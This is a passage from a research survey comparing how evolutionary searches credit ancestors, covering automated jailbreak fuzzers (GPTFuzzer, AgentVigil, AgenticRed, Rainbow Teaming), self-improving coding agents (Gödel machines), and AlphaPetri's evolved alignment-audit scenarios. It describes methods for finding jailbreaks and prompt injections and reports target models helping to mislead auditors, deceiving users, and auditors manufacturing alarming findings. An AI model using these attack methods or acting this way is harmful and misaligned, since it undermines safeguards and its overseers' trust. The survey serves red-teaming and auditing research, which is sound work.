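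*AgentVigil* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) varies the tree again to test AI agents against instructions hidden in the material they read. It passes visit counts up to a prompt's ancestors but passes no reward, so an ancestor loses some of its exploration bonus each time the search uses one of its descendants and gains nothing when the descendant succeeds. This pushes the search away from families it has already explored heavily. A prompt's own score includes a bonus for succeeding on tasks where every earlier prompt had failed, which is closer to AlphaFuzz's reward for novelty than to GPTFuzzer's reward for any success.

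Wang and colleagues found that their search improved much more slowly with random selection. However, they removed the scoring method and the tree together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Selection rules can also differ in which options they neglect, and a rule that commits early can try a good option too few times to show how well it works. *RedTWIZ* (2025) compared four rules for dividing 200 interactions among whole attack strategies, after a first stage that tried each strategy in turn. One strategy worked in 81% to 83% of attempts under three of the rules, including the upper-confidence rule, which used it 36 times. The fourth, an "epsilon-greedy" rule that picks the current leader 70% of the time and a random strategy otherwise, used it only 7 times, with 4 successes.

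### Dependence on the starting pool

A selection rule can only choose among the seeds and their descendants. Yu and colleagues measured how much the seeds matter by running GPTFuzzer with four starting pools. In one experiment, they allowed up to 500 queries for each of the 46 questions on which no human-written template had worked against Llama-2. In the other, they used all 100 questions and 50,000 queries, as in the comparison of selection rules.

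| Starting pool | Resistant questions with a success, of 46 | Average queries per question | Top-1 success, 100 questions | Top-5 success, 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 templates | 43 | 178 | 60% | 87% |
| The 30 that had worked at least once | 45 | 106 | 47% | 90% |
| The best five | 46 | 22 | 57% | 96% |
| The 47 that had never worked | 21 | 359 | 53% | 93% |

Searches that started from templates that had never worked still succeeded on 21 of the 46 resistant questions. They needed about 359 queries on average, against 22 for the best five templates, and the true gap is probably larger because the search stopped at the query limit on the other 25 questions. With the larger budget, the disadvantage nearly disappeared. A search that discards every seed with a score of zero would lose these lineages.

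Only 3 of the 77 templates failed on every question against ChatGPT, however, so at least 44 of the 47 that failed against Llama-2 had already worked on another model. The experiment shows that a search can repair attacks that no longer work, which is easier than inventing new ones.

Good seeds can also account for most of a system's success. In AgentVigil's main experiment, on agents built on OpenAI's o3-mini, the benchmark's handwritten prompts succeeded on 38% of tasks. Wang and colleagues' larger collection of starting prompts reached 63% before any search, and ten rounds of search raised this to 71%. When the search started from the benchmark's prompts, the success rate levelled off after about four rounds.

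The same dependence appears when evolution works on whole attack programs. In *AgenticRed* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes new red-teaming systems after studying an archive of earlier ones. Each generation produces three candidates, and the best joins the archive. The search started from two human-designed systems, which succeeded on 4% and about 50% of harmful requests against Llama-2-7B, and produced one that succeeded on 96%.

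When Yuan and colleagues removed the stronger system and restarted the search, it stopped improving after the second generation. The language model still had all the tools to rebuild the missing system and did reinvent part of the design, but its programs relied more on rewriting prompts. Producing one candidate per generation instead of three, which removes the selection step, lowered the best score by only 6 points. These appear to be single runs, so the exact sizes of the two effects are uncertain, but the difference between them is large.

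A strong start did not keep the search varied either. The programs remained very similar across generations, and mutation and crossover appeared in all ten. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the language model's training on published red-teaming research, which leads it back to known designs. In such a system, the variants depend on the model's training data as well as on the starting pool.

*Compositional Evolutionary Probing of LLM Safety Alignment* isolates the effect of the pool more cleanly, because its search doesn't use a language model to write variants. It assembles prompts from a pool of parts, including phrases and blocks of tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Blocks that repeatedly score well are added to the pool as new parts, so past success shapes later prompts without any record of their ancestry. Six experiments against Llama 3 8B differed only in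 the pool of parts.

The search promoted 40 blocks and covered 53.3% of one category of exploit when it started from a curated pool of 5,000 tokens, but it promoted none when it started from a random pool of the same size. The target and the search method were the same in both experiments, so when a search finds nothing, the cause may be its starting material rather than the strength of the model.

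## The Huxley-Gödel Machine: judging a candidate by its descendants

Outside red teaming, systems that evolve programs have tested inherited credit more directly than GPTFuzzer did. Two such systems from 2025 grew the same kind of family tree, but one chose parents by each candidate's own score and the other by the results of that candidate's descendants.

Both systems evolve coding agents, each made up of a language model and the software around it, such as prompts, editing tools and the steps for fixing a bug. The model stays fixed while the agent rewrites the software, including the parts it uses for rewriting. Each rewritten copy becomes a child of the agent that wrote it. An agent's score is the share of tasks it solves on a programming benchmark. The main benchmarks are SWE-bench Verified, with 500 tasks from real Python projects, and Polyglot, with 225 exercises in several programming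 languages.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) kept every working agent in an archive. The chance of picking an agent as a parent was roughly proportional to its score and inversely proportional to its number of working children. The second factor steers the search towards good agents it has rarely used. However, each working child also lowers its parent's chance of selection, no matter how well the child performs.

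Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. Two of the best agent's ancestors, from rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents, which shows that a score can be misleading. A search that built only on its best agent so far would have passed over both. However, trying more parents takes a long time, and this run alone took about two weeks.

### Clade metaproductivity

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that an agent's score and its potential to produce better agents are different things. Wang and colleagues presented the work in 2026 at the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. Their measure of potential takes its name from the clade, the biologist's term for an ancestor and all its descendants. The clade metaproductivity (CMP) of an agent a is:

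CMP(a) = E[U(the top-rated agent in a's clade when the search ends)]

U is the share of tasks an agent solves, and E is the average over all the ways the rest of the search could go. An agent with a poor score can therefore have a high CMP if its descendants are likely to include a good agent.

Nobody can observe this value during a run, so the Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates it by pooling test results:

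estimated CMP(a) = S(a) / (S(a) + F(a))

S(a) and F(a) are the numbers of tasks that a and all its descendants have solved and failed. A result counts the same for a parent as for a distant ancestor, much like GPTFuzzer's equal credit to all ancestors. In an invented example, two agents each have two children:

| Agent | Own results | Children's results | Pooled results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 and 3 of 10 | 12 of 30 (40%) |
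| B | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 17 of 30 (57%) |

Agent A has the better score, but B has the better estimated CMP.

The estimate does not quite match the definition, because CMP depends on the best agent in a clade and the pooled figure is an average. A clade with one excellent agent and many bad ones would get a low estimate. The search partly corrects for this by testing promising agents more often, which gives their results more weight in the pool.

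### Choosing the next parent

Always picking the agent with the highest estimate would be risky, because some estimates rest on only a few tests. The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses Thompson sampling, which picks at random in a way that reflects this uncertainty. For each agent, it draws a number from a beta distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1:

draw(a) ~ Beta(τ(1 + S(a)), τ(1 + F(a)))

The agent with the highest draw becomes the parent. An agent with few results has a wide curve, so it is sometimes chosen even if its average is low. The number τ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget. It starts at 1 and grows, which narrows the curves and makes the search increasingly favour agents with high averages. In the example, B's draw is higher than A's about 90% of the time at the start and more than 99% of the time once three-quarters of the budget is used.

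The search creates a new agent if the number of agents is at most n^0.6, where n is the number of tests so far, and otherwise runs one more test. This allows about 55 agents after 800 tests. The search chooses which agent to test by Thompson sampling again, but with each agent's own results instead of the pooled ones. At the end, it returns a single agent, also chosen on its own results.

### Predicting the best descendant

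Wang and colleagues examined finished family trees to see how well each guide predicted the highest score among an agent's descendants. They excluded the agent's own results from the pooled estimate, along with the whole branch containing its best descendant, because including that branch would have made the test circular. The guide for the Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA, an earlier system that always modifies its best agent, was the agent's own score. The weighted version of the comparison gives more weight to estimates based on more tests.

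| Guide | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score (SICA) | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Own score (Darwin) | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Pooled clade results (Huxley) | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

These are correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Pooled results had the higher correlation in every column, though the unweighted lead on SWE-bench was small. The test was done in hindsight, so it shows that the rest of a family resembles its best branch, but not that the estimate could have identified the right parent early in the run, when most families had few members. The correlations also appear to come from a different tree for each system, so differences between the trees could explain part of the gap.

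### Benchmark results and computing time

The three systems started from the same agent and had 800 tests each. Wang and colleagues used 60-task subsets of the benchmarks to save money.

| System | SWE-bench score | SWE-bench CPU-hours | Polyglot score | Polyglot CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
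| Huxley | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is about two tasks on each benchmark. Wang and colleagues give one score per system and no variation between runs, so this lead could be due to chance. The difference in computing time is much larger. The Darwin Gödel Machine used 2.4 times as much on SWE-bench and 6.9 times as much on Polyglot. But much of this difference probably comes from scheduling, because the Huxley-Gödel Machine starts a new job whenever a processor is free and can stop testing a weak agent after any task.

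The comparison therefore doesn't isolate inherited credit. A cleaner experiment would keep the new scheduling and choose parents by their own scores.

In a longer run with 8,000 tests on all 500 SWE-bench tasks, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The resulting agent also solved 40.1% of 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, up from 34.8% for the starting agent. Some of the improvement therefore carried over to other tasks, but this result does not separate the effect of inherited credit from that of the other changes either.

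### The theorem about Gödel machines

A Gödel machine is a theoretical program, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003, that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change will increase its expected success. Wang and colleagues prove that a search with access to the true CMP could simulate such a machine, under these assumptions:

- Only the final agent's performance counts, and nothing earns a reward along the way.
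- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it takes the test or what happened before.
- The machine's prover, the part that searches for proofs, knows exactly how performance is measured.
- The budget is finite and known.
- Proofs cost nothing.
- Every self-modification costs exactly one unit of budget.

The proof treats each step as a choice between the current agent and its newest modification. In this setting, an option's CMP equals the expected final performance if the machine chooses that option and then follows its usual rules. Choosing the option with the higher CMP is therefore optimal, and is what a Gödel machine would do. If the two CMPs are equal, the machine keeps the current agent.

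The theorem explains why it is sensible to estimate CMP, but it doesn't guarantee anything about the real system, which only has an estimate of CMP from a limited number of tests. The theorem also applies only to the quality of one final agent, not to how varied the other agents are.

### Discounting credit by distance

The idea of crediting ancestors is much older than language models. Whitacre, Pham and Sarker (2006), in *Credit Assignment in Adaptive Evolutionary Algorithms*, applied it to search operators such as mutation and crossover. They judged an operator by how many later survivors descended from the candidates it made, rather than by the fitness of those candidates, as is usual. They used the result to decide how often to apply each operator. They credit an earlier researcher, Davis, with proposing this use of ancestry.

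In their method, each surviving candidate gives β^x of credit to an ancestor x steps back, with β set to 0.5. A parent gets 0.5, a grandparent gets 0.25, and an ancestor six steps back, the most distant one recorded, gets less than 0.02. Credit shrinks with distance because every step involves chance, which makes it harder to say that a distant ancestor caused the success.

Whitacre and colleagues also removed credit for what they call hitchhiking. Suppose candidate A has one child, B, and B has four surviving children. With only the discount applied, B gets 4 × 0.5 = 2 and A gets 4 × 0.25 = 1. But all of A's credit comes through B, so there is no evidence that A was a good parent in general, and the method reduces A's credit to zero. Whitacre's *Adaptation and Self-Organization in Evolutionary Algorithms* (2007) reported substantial improvements over several other adaptive methods on artificial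 and engineering problems.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine has neither correction. An agent with a single, very successful child gets credit for all of that child's results, so the search may keep returning to the parent even if its other children would be no better than average.

### Three tests from 2026

Yuan, Zhou and Tang (2026), in *From Search to Signal*, used a related kind of credit to train the language model that writes the candidates. Their search evolves programs for four optimisation problems, such as planning delivery routes. Under search-value credit, a program gets a reward only if the search stores it, and the reward is larger if the selection rules make the program more likely to become a parent soon. The program gets this reward before it has any descendants, so the reward depends on its chance of having them rather than on how well they perform.

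They compared search-value credit with two other rewards. One, from the system they built on, depends mainly on whether a program beats its best parent. The other, called tail-weighted, gives most of the reward to the best programs in each batch. When they applied all three to the same records from 21 searches, programs that later became parents received 37.45% of the positive training signal under search-value credit, 27.53% under the original reward and 33.81% under the tail-weighted one. Some of this advantage is built in, because search-value credit uses the same rules that choose the parents.

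It is less clear that the searches improved. With seven runs per problem, search-value credit had the best average result on three of the four problems. But the 95% intervals for its gain over the tail-weighted reward included zero on all four, and those for its gain over the original reward included zero on all but vehicle routing, where the average cost fell from 9.17 to 8.92. Yuan and colleagues also checked how well each reward separated the ancestors of later record-breaking programs from other stored programs, which is harder than predicting which programs become parents. The intervals for search-value credit's advantage over both alternatives again included zero.

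LineageEvo, a system that searches for formulas to predict stock returns, uses ancestry to limit large lineages. In *Lineage-Aware Search Control for LLM-Based Evolutionary Factor Mining*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) start with ten formulas, each the root of a lineage. The search picks a lineage first and then a parent within it. A lineage's chance of being picked depends 80% on the quality of its best current formula and 20% on a bonus that shrinks as the lineage grows. Suppose one lineage has 40 formulas, another has one, and all are equally good. Picking a parent directly from the pool would choose the small lineage 2% of the time, while LineageEvo would choose it 59% of the time.

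In tests on a Chinese stock index, removing this rule and picking parents directly from the pool lowered lineage entropy, which measures how evenly the formulas are spread across lineages, from 2.154 to 0.405. That is equivalent to going from 8.6 lineages of equal size to 1.5, so one or two families had taken over. The formulas also became more similar in structure, with the average distance between them falling from 0.747 to 0.509. They predicted returns less well, and the correlation between prediction and return fell from 0.0512 to 0.0381. Both correlations are small because stock returns are hard to predict.

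LineageEvo also gives the language model notes on which changes have helped or harmed each lineage. Removing these notes cut the correlation to 0.0390, while removing the notes shared by all lineages cut it only to 0.0495. So a lineage's history was useful for deciding how to change a formula as well as which one to change. Liu and colleagues report single figures without variation between runs, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

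*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule for choosing parents but gives the agent more evidence before it rewrites itself. Previously, an agent saw its record of one failed task. In the new version, it can also compare its attempts at two tasks, or compare its attempt at a task with that of an agent from another lineage.

With 200 tests and 24 new agents for each system, the Mendel version raised the score on 60 Polyglot tasks from 50.8% to 93.2%, while the Huxley version reached 77.9%. On SWE-bench, the Mendel version rose from 68.3% to 78.3%, and the Huxley version reached 73.3%. Both systems used the same rule to select parents, so better parent selection does not explain the Mendel version's larger gains.

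Removing the comparisons across lineages cut the Polyglot score to 74.6%, and removing those across tasks cut it to 79.7%. The first figure is below the 77.9% of the Huxley version, which had neither type of comparison. Chance could easily explain that gap, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that cost limited the number of independent runs. Chance is less likely to explain the full system's 15-point lead.

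### One best solution or many failures

Inherited credit is only as reliable as the judge that scored the descendants. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues found this with the Red Queen Gödel Machine, a 2026 system that uses clade scores but replaces its judge as the agents improve. When they kept the old judge's scores, a new judge barely changed the ranking of the agents. Whenever they replace the judge, they therefore delete the old scores and recalculate the clade estimates, which requires retesting some agents. A red team would have the same problem if it updated its judge or if its target changed.

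A larger difficulty in applying these results to red teaming is that the Gödel machines return one best agent, which makes it reasonable to stay with a family that keeps producing high scorers. Repetition is also less of a problem on a coding benchmark, because each agent attempts a task at most once and can raise its score only by solving different tasks. In red teaming, a familiar failure can receive the same reward as a new one, as it can in GPTFuzzer.

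Suppose one family of prompts succeeds in 45 of 50 tests, always eliciting the same failure, and another succeeds in 5 of 50, eliciting a different failure each time. The pooled estimates are 90% and 10%, so Thompson sampling would almost never choose the second family, although that family has found five times as many kinds of failure.

LineageEvo is a partial exception because it is designed to find a varied collection of formulas and reserves some effort for small families. But it balances lineages rather than kinds of failure. *AlphaPetri* instead combines ancestral credit with a bonus for rarity.

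## AlphaPetri: ancestral credit in automated alignment audits

AlphaPetri is a small proposal for evolving the scenarios used by Petri, a tool in which one language model audits another. It picks parent scenarios by multiplying inherited credit by a bonus for rare behaviours, so a family that keeps producing the same failure should lose some of its advantage.

AlphaPetri's developers submitted their account to LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI safety, which rejected it automatically under its rules on AI-written text. A reworded version carries the same rejection notice. According to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, LessWrong rejects posts that score above a threshold in its detector for such text. The rejection was based on the writing, so it is not evidence for or against the results, but it also means that no reviewer checked them.

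### How Petri audits a model

Anthropic released Petri in October 2025 to save researchers the work of building a test environment for every question about a model's behaviour. Each audit starts from a scenario, usually a short paragraph telling an auditor model what to test. In one of Petri's own scenarios, the auditor plays a user in the early stages of a manic episode to see whether the target model goes along with the user's destructive plans.

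Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains that the auditor fills in the rest by writing the target's standing instructions, inventing any tools the target can use and the results they return, and playing the user. It can also roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. The discarded part is removed from the target's context but stays in the auditor's.

A judge model reads the finished transcript and scores it from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as deception and sycophancy. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists 38 dimensions and sets a default limit of 30 turns per conversation. Some dimensions rate the audit itself, for example whether the scenario was realistic, because a badly run audit can produce a misleading score.

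Petri's first release came with 111 scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 more and described how people write them. The writers brainstorm a wide range of behaviours, draft rough scenarios, discard redundant ones, try the rest on a few models and revise them after reading the transcripts.

In May 2026, Anthropic released Petri 3.0 and handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds tools for evaluating AI. Meridian Labs had reached version 3.0.9 by the end of that month. The new version works with Bloom, a tool that generates scenarios from a person's description of a behaviour. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* explains that a language model analyses the description, then writes the scenarios and a scoring guide. Asking for five scenarios with two variations each produces 15 tests.

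AlphaPetri worked with the original 111 scenarios and argued that writing scenarios by hand was the bottleneck. Bloom has since removed much of that bottleneck, but it writes its scenarios before testing the target, so the results don't influence them. AlphaPetri would use the results of each audit to decide which scenarios to vary next.

### The credit rule

When a scenario scores higher than its parent, AlphaPetri credits the gain to its ancestors. Distant ancestors get less than close ones, and all credit fades with time. The software then multiplies a scenario's credit by a bonus for behaviours that its branch has triggered and few other scenarios have:

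rarity = 1 − (number of scenarios that trigger the behaviour / number of all scenarios)

The developers describe the credit rule only in words, so the constants and scores in the following example are illustrative. A parent gets half of its child's gain, a grandparent gets a quarter, and so on.

Scenario A has a child A1, a grandchild A2 and a great-grandchild A3, and all four make the target flatter the user. Scenario B has a child B1 and a grandchild B2, and of these three only B2 triggers a behaviour, deception. Three unrelated scenarios score 1 each and trigger nothing. Four of the ten scenarios trigger flattery, giving it a rarity of 0.6, and one triggers deception, giving it a rarity of 0.9.

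| Scenario | Own score | Equal credit to all ancestors | Credit halved per generation | Halved credit × rarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 6 | 2.13 | 1.28 |
| A1 | 6 | 3 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| A2 | 8 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| A3 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| B1 | 3 | 4 | 2.00 | 1.80 |
| B2 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

B2 scores 4 points more than B1, for example, so B1 gets half of that gain, and multiplying by 0.9 gives 1.8.

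Each rule favours a different parent. Own score favours A3, the most successful flattery scenario. Equal credit, similar to GPTFuzzer's rule for a successful variant, favours A, the founder of the larger family. Halved credit multiplied by rarity favours B1, a weak scenario whose only child found something new. Without the rarity bonus, halved credit would still favour A, by 2.13 to 2.00. AlphaPetri draws parents at random in proportion to their weights, so the favoured scenario is the most likely choice but not a certain one.

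In this example, A3 and B2 have no children and therefore no credit, so a search that strictly followed the formula would never vary them, even though B2 is the only scenario that triggers deception. AlphaPetri would need to give new scenarios some starting credit or reach them through random exploration. The developers include random exploration but don't explain how a new scenario is first chosen as a parent.

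### How one family takes over

Suppose the search now varies A many times in a row, and every new variant scores 8 by drawing out the same flattery. Each variant counts as a 5-point gain because A scored only 3. A rule that rewards gains over the parent can therefore keep crediting a weak ancestor for a failure the search has already found. The next table shows the chance that the search would pick a parent from B's family after 10 or 40 such rounds.

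| Rule | At the start | After 10 rounds | After 40 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | 29% | 10% | 3% |
| Equal credit | 47% | 13% | 4% |
| Halved credit × rarity | 58% | 28% | 22% |
| The same, with credit fading by 10% per round | 58% | 18% | 2% |

The rarity bonus limits the takeover but doesn't prevent it. Every new variant adds to A's credit but also makes flattery more common, which lowers the bonus. The two effects eventually balance, and the chance of picking B's family never falls below about 19%.

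Fading credit makes things worse in this case. The search renews A's credit every round, but it never picks B's family, so that family earns no new credit while its old credit fades. Fading helps when a family did well early on but has since stopped improving. The developers included it so that early wins would not dominate after conditions change. The example is deliberately harsh, since a real search would sometimes pick B's family, which might then earn new credit.

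The rarity formula also barely distinguishes uncommon behaviours from very rare ones. A behaviour triggered by 10 scenarios in 100 has a rarity of 0.90, and one triggered by a single scenario has a rarity of 0.99, so its bonus is only 1.1 times as large. Dividing credit by the number of scenarios that trigger the behaviour would make it 10 times as large.

Rarity also depends on the judge's labels. In the pilot, the judge filed one failure under facilitating terrorism, although the developers considered it a financial cybercrime. A familiar failure with an unusual label would wrongly receive a bonus. A new kind of deception would look common if the judge had already recorded many other cases of deception. A failure that fit none of Petri's dimensions would receive no bonus.

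### Detecting convergence and recovering from it

Because the credit rule can't prevent a takeover by itself, AlphaPetri also monitors the population for signs of one. It tracks the best and average scores, the differences in meaning between scenarios, the number of clusters they form and the share of Petri's behaviours they have triggered. If these measures stall or fall, it starts a temporary recovery, which can include:

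- making more random changes
- bringing back old high-scoring scenarios
- rejecting near-duplicates more strictly
- raising the bonus for novelty and aiming new scenarios at rare behaviours
- reducing old credit, both for families and for types of edit

In the example, cutting the credit of A's family would give B's family another chance, and bringing back old scenarios could return B2 to the pool if the search had dropped it. A takeover by A's family could still go unnoticed for a while, because flattery scenarios on different subjects would look varied and the family could keep setting new best scores. The most useful warning sign here is the share of behaviours triggered, which would stop rising.

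### The pilot

The first experiment targeted deception in Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. AlphaPetri wrote 15 scenarios, and the developers compared them with 15 human-written ones from Petri's original collection. A scenario counted as a hit if the judge gave the target at least 7 out of 10 for unprompted deception towards the user. The evolved scenarios produced 4 hits and the human-written ones 5, which the developers call parity.

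The hit rates are 26.7% and 33.3%, a difference of −6.7 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is:

√(0.267 × 0.733 / 15 + 0.333 × 0.667 / 15) = 0.167

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of 32.7 points, so the approximate 95% interval runs from −39 to +26 points. The evolved scenarios could be far worse than the human-written ones or considerably better. The experiment did not find a difference, but it also does not show that the two sets perform equally well.

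To show parity, the developers would first have to choose the largest difference they would consider negligible. If they chose 10 percentage points and both hit rates were about 30%, they would need roughly 160 scenarios in each group for the confidence interval to fit within that margin, even if the observed difference were zero.

The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the scenarios as independent and evolved scenarios can share ancestors. The two versions of the post also differ on whether the 15 came from one run of three generations or from three runs. The developers don't explain how they chose the human-written scenarios. Petri's collection covers many behaviours, so a random sample would include scenarios not meant to elicit deception, which would give AlphaPetri an advantage.

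Some of the hits also may not have been unprompted deception. In both of the Kimi K2 examples in the post, the target is asked to help mislead auditors or regulators. A target that agrees is cooperating with misuse, which is a real failure but a different one from deceiving its user unprompted. The judge, MiniMax M2, was also one of the two models that wrote the scenarios, so the search may have favoured whatever that model rates as deceptive.

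In the second experiment, the developers took 43 scenarios that AlphaPetri had evolved against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1, including the 15 from the first experiment, and tested them on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The scenarios produced one hit for deception and several for other behaviours, which the developers describe as "modest but real transfer" between models.

One hit in 43 is 2.3%, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 12%. A judge that wrongly flagged 2% of harmless conversations would have a 58% chance of at least one false hit in 43 audits. The experiment also had no human-written scenarios for comparison, so it can't show whether evolution helped. Sonnet 4.5 may have behaved better because it suspected a test. Anthropic found that the model tends to speculate about being tested.

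Neither experiment tested the credit rule separately, because AlphaPetri also learns which types of edit work, copies patterns from successful scenarios and rewards novelty, and the developers never switched off one part while keeping the others. They acknowledge that both family credit and edit credit still need this kind of comparison. Three generations would also leave little time for credit to build up, since even the oldest ancestors would have only two generations of descendants.

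### How to test inherited credit

A fair test would change only the rule for choosing parents. Every version would start with the same scenarios and use the same models, types of edit and number of audits. The extra learning and recovery steps would stay off, because they could hide a difference between the rules. Five versions would be enough to separate the main effects:

- **Own score:** The search picks parents in proportion to their scores.
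- **Own score with rarity:** It multiplies each score by the rarity bonus.
- **Family credit:** It uses halved credit from descendants, with a small starting credit for new scenarios.
- **Family credit with rarity:** It multiplies that credit by the rarity bonus.
- **Shuffled credit with rarity:** It does the same after randomly swapping the credit values among scenarios.

If family credit with rarity did no better than own score with rarity, any improvement would come from the rarity bonus. The shuffled version tests whether family credit helps only by spreading choices more widely. It keeps the same range of credit values but no longer links them to ancestry, so it would do just as well if that were the case.

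The main result should be the number of different failures found with a fixed budget. Researchers would need to define the kinds of failure in advance, and the list should not simply copy the dimensions used for the rarity bonus, because that would favour the versions that receive it. They should also rerun the audit behind each apparent failure several times, because the auditor improvises much of the scenario and two audits from the same paragraph can turn out quite differently.

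A second judge, whose scores the search never uses, should confirm the failures. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained auditors with a reward based on Petri's score for concerning behaviour, and the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings. The search could select misleading scenarios in the same way. People could also check a sample of the transcripts without knowing which version produced them.

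Some targets should have planted behaviours, so that researchers know what there is to find, and others should have none. Rosu and Wang planted behaviours through instructions hidden from the auditor and found that they needed harmless targets in training to keep false alarms low. In a test of AlphaPetri, harmless targets would show how often each version reports failures that aren't there.

The unit of comparison should be a whole run, because scenarios within a run are related. If the number of failures found per run had a standard deviation of three, each version would need about 16 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of three failures. At 200 audits per run, the five versions would need 16,000 audits, before any repeats. That is about 94 times Petri's default set of roughly 170 scenarios, and Meridian Labs estimates that one pass through that set usually takes a few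 hours.

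## Rainbow Teaming: a grid of risk categories and attack styles

A grid can guarantee that other kinds of candidates survive when one family grows large, while a rarity bonus like AlphaPetri's can only slow that family's takeover of the population. The designer lists the kinds in advance, the search reserves one place for each, and a candidate loses its place only to a better one of the same kind. Rainbow Teaming applied this idea to red teaming in 2024, and several later systems build on its design.

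### MAP-Elites

Rainbow Teaming is based on MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015) described in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* for problems such as robot design, where an engineer may want many good answers instead of one. The engineer chooses a performance score, such as a robot's speed, and a few features to vary, such as its height and weight. Dividing each feature into intervals produces a grid, and the search looks for the fastest robot in every cell, such as the fastest one that is tall and light.

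The search begins with some random candidates and files each one in the cell that matches its features. It then repeats these steps:

1. It picks a filled cell at random and uses the candidate there, called the elite, as the parent.
2. It makes an altered copy of the parent.
3. It measures the copy's features and score.
4. It stores the copy in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds an elite with a lower score. Otherwise, it discards the copy.

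Every elite has the same chance of becoming a parent, however low its score. Ancestors get no credit for their descendants, and a copy can end up in a different cell from its parent.

Suppose a red team lists three kinds of harm and three styles of prompt, and its search has found six prompts. The table shows their scores, and the arrows mark what changes after four more candidates.

| | Role play | Slang | Hypothetical question |
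|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 0.90 | 0.80 → 0.82 | 0.70 → 0.75 |
| Leaks of private data | 0.30 | empty | 0.20 |
| Help with fraud | empty → 0.60 | 0.10 | empty |

The first three new candidates all draw out insults. The search discards the role-play candidate, which scores 0.85, because its cell already holds one that scores 0.90. The other two score 0.82 and 0.75 and replace lower-scoring candidates in their cells. None of the three affects the rows for private data and fraud.

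A search that kept only the six highest-scoring prompts would have accepted all three candidates and dropped the three weakest prompts, leaving only insults in its population.

The grid still has the fraud prompt that scored 0.10, and the search has a one in six chance of picking it as the next parent. If the search chose parents in proportion to their scores, the chance would be about 3%. In this example, the search picks the fraud prompt, and a role-play version of it scores 0.60 and fills an empty cell.

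The grid can also lose useful candidates. The discarded insult that scored 0.85 might have exposed a different weakness from the one that scored 0.90, but they shared a cell and only one could stay. Selection within a cell still depends on the score, so the search can get stuck there, although candidates from other cells give it another way to improve.

Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns in an eight-pixel image. The grid's features were a network's connection cost and its modularity. Over 20 runs per method, MAP-Elites filled more cells than ordinary evolution, random sampling or novelty search with local competition. It also found better single networks than ordinary evolution, even though ordinary evolution selected only for performance. Mouret and Clune suggest that the problem is deceptive and that the variety of networks helped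 the search get around dead ends.

They also traced the ancestry of four elites and found that the lineages often passed through many regions of the grid. A good candidate of one kind can therefore descend from mediocre candidates of other kinds. The paper was an early draft, and they planned to redo all the experiments.

### How Rainbow Teaming uses the grid

Samvelyan and colleagues built a grid of 10 risk categories, such as criminal planning and self-harm, and 10 attack styles, such as role play and misspellings. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt.

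Rainbow Teaming chooses a destination cell before generating a new prompt, whereas MAP-Elites generates a modified copy first and then assigns it to a cell. In each round, Rainbow Teaming picks a parent prompt at random and separately picks a destination cell, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak. A language model rewrites the parent twice, once to fit the destination's risk category and once to fit its attack style. The system discards the result if its wording is too similar to the parent's, and otherwise sends it to the target.

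Rainbow Teaming directs its search by choosing which grid cell to improve, whereas GPTFuzzer and AlphaPetri choose which parents to use. It favors cells whose current prompts are weak, not cells whose prompts had successful ancestors.

The judge then compares the responses to the new and stored prompts several times, swapping their order, and a majority vote decides which prompt occupies the cell. Samvelyan and colleagues preferred this to a numerical score because language models agree with people more often when they compare two responses than when they grade one. A score also has a maximum, and once a stored prompt reaches it, a better prompt can't score higher.

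However, a comparison shows only which response is worse, so the cell keeps one of the two prompts even if both responses are harmless. Rainbow Teaming therefore used GPT-4 and Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, to check separately whether the stored prompts worked.

### Success rates and simpler baselines

The targets were small open models from 2023 and 2024, so the success rates are dated. After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged that about 92% of the stored prompts succeeded against Llama 2-chat 7B and Llama 3-Instruct 8B, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. A system prompt that stressed safety cut the rate against Llama 2 to 51%, but it also made the model refuse some harmless questions.

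Rainbow Teaming outperformed both a version that wrote every prompt from scratch and one that reworked each cell's own prompt without borrowing from other cells. Lineages in the second version could not cross between cells, so its lower success rate supports the idea that one kind of prompt can be a stepping stone to another.

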